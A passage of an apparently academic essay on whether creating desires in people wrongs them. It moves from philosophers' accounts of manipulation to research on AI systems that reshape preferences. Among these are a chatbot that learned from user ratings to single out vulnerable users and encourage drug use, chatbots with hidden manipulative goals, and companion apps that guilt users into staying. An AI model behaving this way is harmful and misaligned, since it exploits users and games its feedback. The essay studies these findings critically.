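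Frankfurt denied that history matters in this way. He thought that if people wholeheartedly identify with the desires they act on, it makes no difference how they acquired those desires. His view has the advantage that two people who are exactly alike now can't differ in autonomy because of their pasts. But it implies that once the dean has finished, Beth is as autonomous as Ann, and many people find that harder to accept.

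If Mele is right, he has explained why the desire isn't Beth's own, but not why the dean wronged her. The Parkinson's patients described earlier got urges to gamble from their medicine, which bypassed their reasoning just as thoroughly. If their doctors warned them about this risk and they judged the treatment worth it, it is hard to see who wronged them. To explain why creating a desire in someone wrongs them, we would need to add something about what the person creating it intended, or what the other person had agreed to.

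### Damage to the capacity to manage one's desires

Cave's answer is about what one person does to another's ability to decide what to care about. He calls a person's conscious favourable attitudes towards things "concerns", and contrasts them with other motives, such as a compulsion that someone keeps out of mind. He first defined motive manipulation as using another person's non-concern motive, without force, threats or fraud, to make her act differently from how she would have acted given her circumstances and her own ranking of her concerns. The man who sent his companion home to check the stove used motive manipulation.

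Cave objects to such conduct because of a principle he calls Modest Autonomy, under which people should not threaten one another's capacity to add to, drop, reorder, revise or pursue their concerns. The principle protects this capacity, not success in using it. For example, someone who opens a hot dog stand across the road from yours may cost you money, but you can still decide how much you care about selling hot dogs as well as you could before.

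The original definition is about using a motive someone already has, so it doesn't clearly cover a dealer who creates one. In *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, Cave extends the principle to cover changes to people's motives. His main example is Ross Jeffries, a pickup artist in Neil Strauss's book *The Game*. Jeffries asks an uninterested waitress questions that make her remember being attracted to other people, then uses gestures and touches to attach those feelings to himself. Cave says this bypasses her rationality because Jeffries doesn't try to give her any belief that, if true, would be a reason to want him. Someone who pretends to be fascinated by a date's dull story is also manipulating, but he doesn't violate the principle because he gives his date an apparent reason.

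Cave can explain why it matters that the dealer acts on purpose. He compares a planned drowning with an accidental one. Culture and upbringing change people's motives all the time without engaging their reason, but a person who does so deliberately hijacks someone else's efforts to manage her own motives. That distinguishes the dealer from both Hayek's neighbours and the Parkinson's doctors. Cave says the wrong is there even if the damage is trivial or the victim ends up better at managing her motives than before. It can be outweighed, since he treats Modest Autonomy as one moral principle among several.

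Even a single craving can impair Ana's capacity to manage her motives, though she can still think about them and wish that this one would go. Managing one's motives includes being able to drop some of them, and people find it hard to drop addictive desires.

Cave's account still leaves out some cases that look wrong. He describes Pat, who is unsure about the relationship with Sam and resolves not to have sex with Sam for a month. Sam charms Pat, follows Pat to bed and arouses Pat until Pat gives in. Cave accepts that this is the kind of seduction he wants to condemn and that his principle doesn't cover it, because Sam only strengthens a desire Pat already had. The same would be true of the dealer who sells to someone already addicted.

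The principle also seems to imply that the midwife wrongs the mother, since the mother probably couldn't stop loving the baby if she tried. Cave could say that the good of the child outweighs the wrong, but it is strange to think that there was any wrong to outweigh. The earlier explanation, that most mothers want to feel this love, is more natural, but it makes whether the midwife wrongs the mother depend on the mother's approval.

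### Why later approval proves little

People often defend an influence by saying that the person influenced is now glad of it. Arrington did this when he mentioned buying things again without regret. This argument has a problem even when nobody has manipulated anyone. Parfit imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regretting it. If he had gone to the party, he might never have regretted that either. If lack of regret proved that he had chosen the better evening, each evening would then be better than the other.

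The problem is worse if the influence itself causes the approval. Heathwood describes a billionaire who offers you a permanent new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends and a career you don't want. You would also take a "complacency pill", which would gradually make you want all this and stop missing your old life. The new life would satisfy far more of your desires than your present one. Heathwood accepts that it would be better for you, but he would turn it down and doesn't think that this would be irrational.

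Now suppose that the dealer adds something to his drug that makes Ana glad to crave it. We would learn very little from her gladness about whether the craving was good for her, because she would almost certainly be glad either way. We can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that a change in someone's desires is equally likely to have been good or bad for them, before we hear what they think of it. With ordinary changes, suppose that people approve of 80 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones. With changes caused by the dealer's improved drug, they approve of 99 percent of the good ones and 95 percent of the bad ones.

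| How the change came about | Chance it was good, if the person approves | Chance it was good, if the person disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary experience | 80% | 20% |
| A drug that also produces approval | 51% | 17% |

Approval after taking the drug raises the estimate only from 50 to 51 percent (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 0.51). Disapproval is still informative, because the drug nearly always prevents it. If Ana still objected to her craving after taking such a drug, we should take her objection seriously.

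Despite this argument, approval that comes after a change can still count. Parents are glad to have had their children partly because parenthood changed what they care about, but their gladness also depends on how things go, and some regret it. Later approval counts if the person would have stopped approving had the change turned out badly for them.

### Agreeing in advance, reflecting and being able to undo it

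Approval given in advance avoids this problem, because the new desire can't have produced it. If Ana asks a psychologist to make her enjoy studying, we know she wanted this before anyone changed her. But people often don't know what they are agreeing to, as with the craving in the open offer. They can also be wrong to refuse, like the person in Heathwood's example who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if they did. Even though their refusal is a poor guide to what would be good for them, it is still a good reason not to slip the food into their dinner.

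Agreement also has limits. The dealer who makes the open offer can say that Ana accepted the risk of a craving, as the Parkinson's patients accepted the risk of their urges. But their doctors were trying to treat an illness and would have preferred the urges not to appear, while the dealer was counting on the craving to make him money. If he knew that Ana would probably wish she had refused, her consent seems unlikely to answer every complaint she could make.

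We could instead ask what Ana would approve of on reflection, if she knew how the desire arose and what it would do to her life. Crisp and Christman have roughly this test in mind. It applies even to people who never had a chance to consent, but Beth would pass it, because she would reflect with the values that the brainwashers gave her. We can partly avoid this problem by also asking what she would have said before they changed her. In Parfit's case the two answers agree, since you would prefer not to be addicted whether or not he injected you. Such agreement is much stronger evidence than approval only before or only after the change. In the billionaire's case the answers conflict, and there is no obvious neutral standpoint from which to choose between them.

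Being able to undo a change helps in a different way, because the person doesn't have to predict what it will be like. Suppose the dealer gives Ana an antidote along with the first dose. If she tries the drug, thinks it over with a clear head and keeps the craving, her choice is better evidence that she accepts it than her saying she is happy with it. But the craving may stop her from taking the antidote, and then not taking it shows very little. It would be safer if the craving wore off by itself and Ana had to ask for it again while she was free of it. Real drugs don't work this way, because repeated doses can change the brain for years.

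Even a perfect antidote would not excuse the secret dose. Someone who borrows a car without asking and returns it undamaged has still taken it without permission, and the antidote would not give Ana back the Thursday evening she lost.

### Two doubts about blaming manipulation

Shlomo Cohen, who treats manipulation as a cluster of features, argued in 2025 that it is "not even typically bad". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it seems bad because people focus on extreme examples. He counts as manipulation many harmless kinds of influence without which social life would be much harder, such as calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to ease a conversation.

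Cohen can still condemn the dealer. But if Cohen is right, showing that the dealer manipulated Ana isn't enough to show that he wronged her. The encyclopedia replies that ordinary speakers usually mean to criticise someone when they call them manipulative, and that a neutral definition only changes the question to why the wrongful cases are wrong. The reply seems fair, although Cohen could accept the second point.

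Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that we don't need to define manipulation to answer the important moral questions about it. In the case of the open offer, for example, philosophers who disagree about whether the dealer is manipulating Ana can still ask what she agreed to, whether he expected her to regret it, and how hard he knew it would be for her to stop. If he expected her to regret it and kept selling to her when she asked for help in quitting, she would have a serious complaint against him however we define manipulation.

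## How an automated system can come to create desires without anyone intending it

Whether the dealer wronged Ana depends partly on what he knew and expected. But an automated system could leave her with a similar craving even if nobody who built or ran it expected it to. The system only needs a score that rises when people want certain things, and a way to affect what they want.

### How a score can reward changing what people want

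Suppose Ana installs a video app. The company measures success by the minutes people spend watching, and it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that raise its score. The program can raise Ana's minutes by finding videos she already wants to see, or by showing her videos that leave her wanting more of the same tomorrow. Nobody has to design the second method. If some of the video sequences the program tries happen to have this effect, they earn more minutes, and training makes the program use them more often. The engineers may notice only that viewing has gone up, and assume the program has become better at predicting what people like.

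Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an incentive for a behaviour if it increases the system's reward during training. Incentives can be found by drawing a diagram of causes and effects. If one arrow runs from the program's recommendations to Ana's wants, and another from her wants to the program's later score, the program has an incentive to change what she wants. It may still fail to do so, for instance because it has too little data or too little influence over her. A company can also create pressure to change users' wants without reinforcement learning. Engineers might train a program only to predict the next click, but repeatedly adjust and retrain it and keep whichever version earns the most. Their choices would then favour versions that change users in profitable ways.

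Real recommenders may already have learned cruder tricks. Companies have had to demote angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that their programs had been promoting such content because it got clicks. Carroll and colleagues allow that supply and demand probably explain part of this. Getting someone to click on a misleading headline also doesn't give them a new intrinsic desire. A recommender cannot addict a user with a single recommendation, just as the dealer cannot addict Ana with a single dose. To learn to addict users, a program would need training that rewards effects over many steps. By 2023 YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering such training, partly because they hoped it would reduce clickbait.

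### The heroin model

A system designed to satisfy people's preferences instead of collecting clicks can still change those preferences. In *Heroin model* (2016), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes a tiny invented world in which this happens. The system infers what people want from their behaviour and treats those wants as fixed. It changes them even though it seems to have no reason to, since its own assumptions imply that it can't.

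The AI in this world can only force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person then responds in one of five ways: strongly seeking out more heroin, seeking it, being indifferent, avoiding it or strongly avoiding it. These responses have almost no value in themselves, but they show what the person wants. Anyone who has heroin forced on them will strongly seek more, and anyone left alone will moderately avoid it. The AI does not have this information at first.

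Armstrong considers various utility functions the person might have, each of which assigns a number to how good an outcome is for them. If the person strongly prefers heroin, forcing it on them is worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth −2. If they mildly prefer to avoid it, the values are −1 and 1. Armstrong also allows utility functions that depend on what the AI does. For example, U(++,−) describes someone who strongly prefers heroin if the AI forces it on them but mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. Forcing is worth 2, because they get something they now strongly want, and not forcing is worth 1, because they go without something they mildly dislike. The person can have five possible attitudes in each situation, so there are 25 utility functions, five of which stay the same whatever the AI does.

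The AI also assumes that the person is rational, meaning that their response always matches their utility function. It begins with sensible beliefs, assigning a 45 percent chance that the person is strongly averse to heroin, a 45 percent chance that they are mildly averse, and 10 percent to everything else. On these beliefs, forcing heroin on the person is worth at most 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, and not forcing it is worth at least 1.15, so the AI leaves the person alone.

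Suppose the AI learns exactly how people respond. A rational person who was simply averse to heroin would avoid it even after a forced dose, so the AI has to rule out simple aversion. Of the 25 utility functions, only U(++,−) predicts both responses correctly, so its probability rises to 1, however unlikely the AI thought it before. Forcing is now worth 2 and not forcing is worth 1, so the AI forces heroin on the person.

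Armstrong argues that the AI was wrong to assume that people are rational. Heroin makes people seek more heroin whatever they wanted before, so their seeking it is not evidence of their earlier preferences. If the AI knew this, it could learn only from people left alone, who mildly avoid heroin. Five utility functions fit that avoidance. One of them, simple mild aversion, began with a probability of 45 percent, and the other four shared at most 10 percent, so the probability of simple mild aversion would rise to at least 0.45 / 0.55, or about 82 percent.

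| What the AI knows | Value of forcing heroin | Value of not forcing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| People probably dislike heroin | At most −1.15 | At least 1.15 | Leaves the person alone |
| Exactly how people respond, assuming they are rational | 2 | 1 | Forces heroin |
| Exactly how people respond, and that forced heroin creates the desire | At most −0.45 | 1 | Leaves the person alone |

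Further observation would not lead the AI from the second row to the third. It can explain any behaviour as rational by making the utility function complicated enough, so its predictions are already perfect and no new evidence counts against them. It became dangerous by getting better at predicting people. If it drugged Ana, it would take her craving as evidence that she had always preferred heroin in the event that someone forced it on her, and would calculate that her preferences had never changed.

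### Comparing life with the drug and without it

A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that nobody's behaviour could show which of the two situations is better for them. Subtracting 1,000 from U(++,−) whenever the AI forces heroin makes forcing worth −998 and leaves not forcing worth 1. The person's responses stay the same, because they choose only what to do after the AI has acted, and the subtraction lowers the value of every outcome after a forced dose equally. An AI that settled on the original function would force heroin and one that settled on the altered function would not, but neither could determine from any observation which function was correct.

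Armstrong agreed that an AI would need some rule for putting different utility functions on a common scale. He said his original model used an AI that estimates the size of a reward from what people do afterwards. Such an AI would take a desperate search for heroin as a sign that life with heroin was worth more. The commenter asked why the search wouldn't instead be a sign that life without heroin had become terrible, and Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. A drug that only relieved its own withdrawal symptoms would make people search just as hard, and they would be worse off for having taken it.

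As a remedy, the commenter proposed checking whether people try to bring the event about or prevent it. If Ana saw the AI coming with a syringe and bolted her door, the AI would have evidence that she ranked the drugged life lower. This check doesn't help the people in Armstrong's model, or someone whose dealer spikes their coffee, because they have no chance to act beforehand.

The objection shows that an AI that learns about behaviour won't necessarily force heroin on someone. Whether it does depends on how its designers set the scale, perhaps without thinking about it. The company behind the video app has already set its scale by counting every minute the same. A minute that Ana watches because of a craving adds as much to the score as a minute of something she would have chosen anyway.

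Armstrong thought that once the person was addicted, the AI could name any goal and offer them more heroin for agreeing that this was what they really wanted. If the AI still assumed that the person was rational, it could take their agreement as proof that they wanted it.

### Whose preferences should the system serve?

Armstrong's AI goes wrong by treating preferences as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should do if its designers acknowledge that it can change people's preferences. In their model, a person's cognitive state includes whatever affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function for scoring those actions. The system's actions can change the person's state, so the designers have to decide which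 state's scores to use.

Their main example is Bob, who starts with ordinary views. Suppose the system has three steps. At each step, it can show him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary views. With his ordinary views, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100 and the system doing nothing at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them at 100 and the system doing nothing at −100.

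| Whose preferences score each step | Conspiracy content every time | Nothing every time | What scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Nothing |
| Bob's current preferences at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Conspiracy content |
| Bob's final preferences | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | Conspiracy content |

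Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning are closest to the second row, because people click on what they want at the time. Training a chatbot on human ratings is closer to the third, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. With final preferences, the system scores higher by converting Bob even if there is only one step (100 against 10). With current preferences, converting him scores 110 less than doing nothing on the first step and 90 more on each later step, so the total is higher from the third step on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions, where the system can switch the person from one to the other but not back. If the switch raises the average score in the long run, a system that serves current preferences will make it, provided that it plans far enough ahead.

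Making a system plan less far ahead does not reliably prevent manipulation. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait, even if this later loses people's trust. With a longer horizon, it would avoid clickbait but could also learn slower ways to influence people.

Serving Bob's initial preferences looks safe only because he began with ordinary views. If he had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one and tried to steer him back if he lost interest. Serving a person's initial preferences can even cause them to lose those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although by then he would score each step at −10.

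The objection to the heroin model also applies to comparing different versions of Bob. If we subtract 200 from both of the conspiracy theorist's scores, he still prefers conspiracy content to nothing (−100 against −300). But three steps of it now total −300 by his current preferences, so the system would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves. They add that letting Bob choose his own numbers wouldn't settle the matter, because ordinary Bob could keep raising the penalty for converting him and the conspiracy theorist could keep raising the reward.

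The numbers also leave out how the change came about. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores the nudge at −100, and once energised, she scores it at 100. Every number is the same as in Bob's case, but many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it can't match both judgments.

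The adviser and the dealer could look the same in this model too, because each changes Ana's cognitive state so that she scores buying the medicine higher. Designers could try to treat changes in belief separately. Carroll and colleagues think that would be reasonable, but doubt that current methods for learning what people want can reliably separate beliefs from preferences.

They compare eight possible objectives. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person would score the result at least as high as the result of inaction. For Bob and Diana, this means doing nothing. They conclude that each objective either permits objectionable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be much use. Their examples are simple, but real-life complications would probably make choosing an objective harder.

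### Recommenders and chatbots with simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured this kind of conflict with simulated users by comparing an ordinary recommender with one penalised for shifting users' preferences.

| Preferences used to score the recommendations | Ordinary recommender | Penalised recommender |
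|---|---|---|
| Those users had after seeing its recommendations | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those users had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that checked only whether users liked what they were getting would choose the ordinary recommender. This is Galbraith's dependence effect in a measurable form. The simulation shows that the effect can be large if people's preferences shift as its designers assumed, but it can't show how often real people's preferences shift that way.

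Real users might also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people in a social network who sometimes ignore recommendations so that their innate preferences don't change too much. To resist this way, a user has to notice their tastes are drifting and know what they were originally.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, put less weight on innate preferences. They review evidence that people form preferences by using tools, dealing with other people and even answering questions about what they prefer. They therefore propose that designers treat alignment as governing how preferences change over time. If they are right, the third row of the table is a less neutral standard than it looks, because random recommendations would shape people too. Carroll and colleagues had already asked in 2023 whether having no recommender means a random feed, posts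 in date order, a competitor's app or no app at all.

Kinds of influence differ, even though there is no neutral starting point. Hayek's taste for Jane Austen came from other people too, but it wasn't a craving. Kanwal and Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments such as plans and identities, and values. Minutes of viewing probably reflect the first layer best. The video app could increase Ana's viewing time on Thursday evening by strengthening a short-term want at the expense of her plan to take the course.

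*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether chatbots would learn to influence users in harmful ways from approval alone. The researchers started with a small language model that was mostly well behaved after earlier safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

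Some of the simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, much as the dealer does when he offers a free sample. Other users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to take drugs, and it learned to encourage those who would reward it. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward such encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from hints that they were gullible or dependent, and behaved properly with everyone else. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

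The researchers didn't reward the chatbot for manipulation itself, but they did build users whom it could please by manipulating them. They describe the smoking setup as unrealistic, and justify it by the finding that a small vulnerable minority is enough. The experiment is also better evidence about exploiting desires than about creating them. The users who talked to the therapist already wanted drugs, so the chatbot was closer to a dealer who sells to someone already addicted. Still, the experiment shows that a chatbot can learn to find such people through training without anyone asking it to.

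### Whether this is manipulation

Suppose the video app leaves Ana with an urge to watch that she would rather not have, and she misses her course because of it. Many definitions of manipulation discussed earlier don't clearly cover this case. Noggle's 1996 account depends on what the manipulator believes, and Gorin and Renzo both require deliberate influence.

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short version of Jessica Pepp and colleagues' paper "Manipulative Machines", uses an example to show why a machine's engineers can't always be called the real manipulators. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest people. The algorithm comes to show users in the United States extreme right-wing propaganda that urges insurrection, together with advertisements for guns, because this keeps them watching. Some viewers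 like the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. The engineer expected none of this, yet the viewers still seem to be victims of manipulation, at least those who hate what they are watching.

Pepp and colleagues therefore drop the requirement of intention, but they can't count all influence that bypasses reasoning as manipulation. Daniel, who is three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with and feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. Pepp and colleagues therefore add that an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to bypass people's reasoning partly explains why it is there. The algorithm shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching more than they would rationally choose to, but the effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the stranger looks like his former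 partner.

This condition also correctly excludes the Parkinson's drugs, since doctors don't prescribe them for the urges they cause. But it may still include too much. The way newborns cry probably evolved partly because it got adults to respond without stopping to think, so the account seems to imply that babies manipulate their parents. People do say this, but usually as a joke.

Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* defines manipulation as negligent influence. To avoid manipulating someone, an influencer must use a method that reveals the person's reasons to them, and must be ready to choose a different method if it doesn't. Revealing reasons means helping someone to act on good reasons because they recognise them, and it can involve feelings as well as arguments. A person can therefore manipulate without planning to, for example by sulking because they are consumed by the need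 to get their way. In separate work on digital well-being, Klenk argues that newsfeed algorithms manipulate users because they lack any intention to reveal users' reasons through their influence.

A thunderstorm that keeps Ana at home doesn't intend to reveal her reasons either, but it doesn't select a means of influencing her. A newsfeed does select among posts, so Klenk's account can cover it if this selection counts as choosing. He first called the missing concern "carelessness", but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" made readers think of lazy people, and many manipulators are careful schemers. "Indifference" suits a program slightly better, though we normally call someone indifferent only if they could have cared.

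The two accounts disagree when a feed does something useful. Suppose it shows Ana an accurate article about migraine medicine because articles like that get clicks. On Pepp and colleagues' account, this isn't manipulation, since the article gives her reasons and doesn't bypass her thinking. Klenk's account counts it as manipulation because the feed would have shown her nonsense if nonsense had got more clicks. His view seems too strict for the same reason as Gorin's view of the adviser on commission. Pepp and colleagues' account is more useful for deciding whether a system has installed a desire, because it depends on how the article affected her.

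In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues examine incentive, intent, covertness and harm as possible parts of a definition of manipulation, but they don't choose a single definition. An incentive isn't enough by itself, since a system may never act on it, and it isn't strictly necessary, since an untrained program could hit on a manipulative strategy by luck. Requiring intent helps to exclude such accidents. They attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, and they say that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. But researchers don't agree on how to measure intent, and they often can't inspect what a program predicts or aims at.

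Covertness is also a difficult criterion to apply. Carroll and colleagues argue that an influence someone knows about is persuasion if they meaningfully agree to it and coercion if they don't. The open offer fits neither description well, because Ana agreed to the first dose, but her agreement doesn't turn the later craving into persuasion. It is also unclear what a user would have to know about an algorithm for its influence not to be covert. Ana may know that a program chooses her videos without knowing what it has learned about her, and the engineers may not know what it has learned either.

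To judge harm, we have to compare Ana with how she would otherwise have been and decide which changes are bad. Some researchers avoid this by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But that definition would include a program that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. Such a program is supposed to change what students believe, and a student can consent to its influence by asking for it.

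On these four tests, the app has an incentive to give Ana the urge, and the effect is probably covert and harmful. Whether the app has intent depends on how it works. A program that predicts how her habits will change and plans accordingly comes closer to having intent than one that only repeats whatever scored well before. Ana's urge could be the same in both cases, so we can ask whether the company should have prevented it without first settling the question of intent. According to Cardiff University, companies should take appropriate precautions before they release such algorithms. If the engineers discover after release that some users keep watching against their own wishes, and the company leaves the program as it is because viewing is up, it can no longer say that it did not expect the result.

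## What experiments show about apps and AI systems changing what people want

The simulated users in the previous section changed their preferences because researchers had programmed them to. Experiments on real people are harder to interpret because nobody can observe a desire directly. Researchers can record what people say, what they choose and how long they stay on an app, but each can change for several reasons. If Ana's video app gets her to skip the course, the app may have given her a craving or shown her a false notice that the course was full.

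### Chatbots that steer beliefs and choices

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again. One group had a neutral chatbot that tried to help, another had one with a hidden aim, and a third had one with a hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics. In the purchasing decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 percent of cases with either manipulative chatbot and in 28 percent with the neutral one (36 percent according to the paper's abstract). In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42 and 13 percent. The list of tactics made almost no difference.

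These are large effects on ratings and hypothetical choices. But someone who prefers a subscription after a chatbot has praised it may just believe it is good value, in which case the new preference is a derived desire. More than three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative chatbot described it as helpful, which suggests they took what it told them as advice. Afterwards the researchers told everyone which option had been best. Asking for the ratings a third time at that point would have been a simple version of the correction test.

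In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave two versions of the chatbot the same kind of hidden goal, but told one to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt and the other not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read one-sided arguments on cards, so the studies measured what a conversation adds to biased information. Participants also made choices that seemed to involve real money, such as whether to invest a bonus they had earned.

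On investments, both chatbots changed more beliefs than the cards did and got more people to stake their bonus. On public policy, they changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to sign petitions, but didn't significantly affect donations. The health study came closest to measuring what people wanted. Participants said which of two invented food supplements they preferred, and could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply. The chatbot with manipulative instructions reversed more people's preferences than the cards did, but neither chatbot got significantly more people to pay. Even a reversed preference would probably be derived, since people want a sleeping tablet because they think it will help them sleep.

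In the policy study, 30 percent of the first chatbot's replies contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 9 percent of the second's, yet the two were about equally effective. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs. This is only a correlation, and the chatbot may have used these appeals when people were already resisting.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 participants each discussed an everyday problem with GPT-4o, which in some groups had a hidden incentive. One of the harmful incentives was to make the user depend on the chatbot emotionally and rely less on other people. Participants rated a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Harmful incentives moved their ratings by about 10 points in the intended direction, while prosocial incentives had almost no effect,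 perhaps because people already agreed with the prosocial statements. Overall, the hidden incentives had a small effect relative to ordinary chatbots, a fifth of a standard deviation. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user made no significant difference.

A chatbot that encourages a lonely person to depend on it resembles the dealer more closely than anything in the other two trials does. But Shen and colleagues measured whether people agreed with a statement after one conversation, not whether they sought out the chatbot the next day. All three trials give good evidence that AI systems can act like a dishonest adviser, but they don't establish whether such systems can also act like the dealer.

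### Chatbots that delay goodbye

The time people spend in an app can be a misleading measure of how much they want to be there, because the app may pressure them to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. The researchers had a language model play the user in 1,200 short chats, then say goodbye. On five of the apps, 37 percent of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, hints of something more to come, or other pressure to stay. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs to promote wellness, never did this.

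In one experiment, 1,161 people each chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random.

| How the chatbot replied to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the person a peaceful day | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hinted that it had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Pretended to grab the person's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
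| Complained of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Protested that the person was leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Said that it existed only for the person | 42 | 0.9 |

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite to the chatbot, and some were annoyed with it. Having to say "I'm leaving" twice keeps someone in the app longer without making them want to be there more.

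The hint worked differently, by making people curious. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, those who received the hint rated their curiosity at about 68 out of 100, compared with about 51 for those who received a neutral farewell. The two groups gave almost the same ratings for how enjoyable it would be to continue. The chatbot had therefore created a desire to hear what it would say next. Like the adviser, though, it gave people an apparent reason to stay, and the desire would presumably end once they heard the answer. The hint was equally effective after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so its effect didn't depend on any bond with the chatbot.

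The experiment is weak evidence that a chatbot can defeat an intention to leave. A message on the screen told participants to say goodbye when their 15 minutes were up, so many of them had probably formed no plan of their own. A stronger test would wait until people decided to leave, record what they meant to do next and check whether they did it.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The exchange with the grabbed arm raised the average rating from 46 to 74 out of 100. The hint, which had kept people longest, had no significant effect, so a company that watched only for complaints would have little reason to remove it.

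### Habit and self-control on social media

Experimenters can also take an influence away and see whether people want it less. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) did this with about 2,000 American adults who used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. While the payments lasted, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

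About a third of the reduction therefore remained at first, and a fifth remained in the second period. Economists call this habit formation, meaning that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. If demand falls when people stop, earlier use was probably helping to sustain it. We would expect this if the apps had been strengthening a craving, but other explanations fit too. After three weeks away, a person has fewer conversations to return to and may have found that evenings are pleasant without a phone, and both would be reasons to use the apps less.

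In a separate part of the experiment, some participants received a tool for limiting their daily use of each app, and they usually couldn't override a limit on the same day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 percent set limits that constrained them and kept them to the end. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. This is more direct evidence about endorsement than any result from the chatbot trials, because people who are willing to pay to restrict themselves evidently don't approve of everything they do on their phones.

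Allcott and colleagues combine these results in an economic model and estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. *Digital addiction* (2026), their later policy brief, reports that the effect is less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than an hour for 32 percent. The averages call for caution because the study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, the researchers recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade.

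The experiment also can't show where the unwanted desire came from. People eat more cake than they mean to even when no one has manipulated them. To show that an app's design was responsible, the researchers would have had to compare versions of the app, or compare its users with similar people who had never had it.

### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

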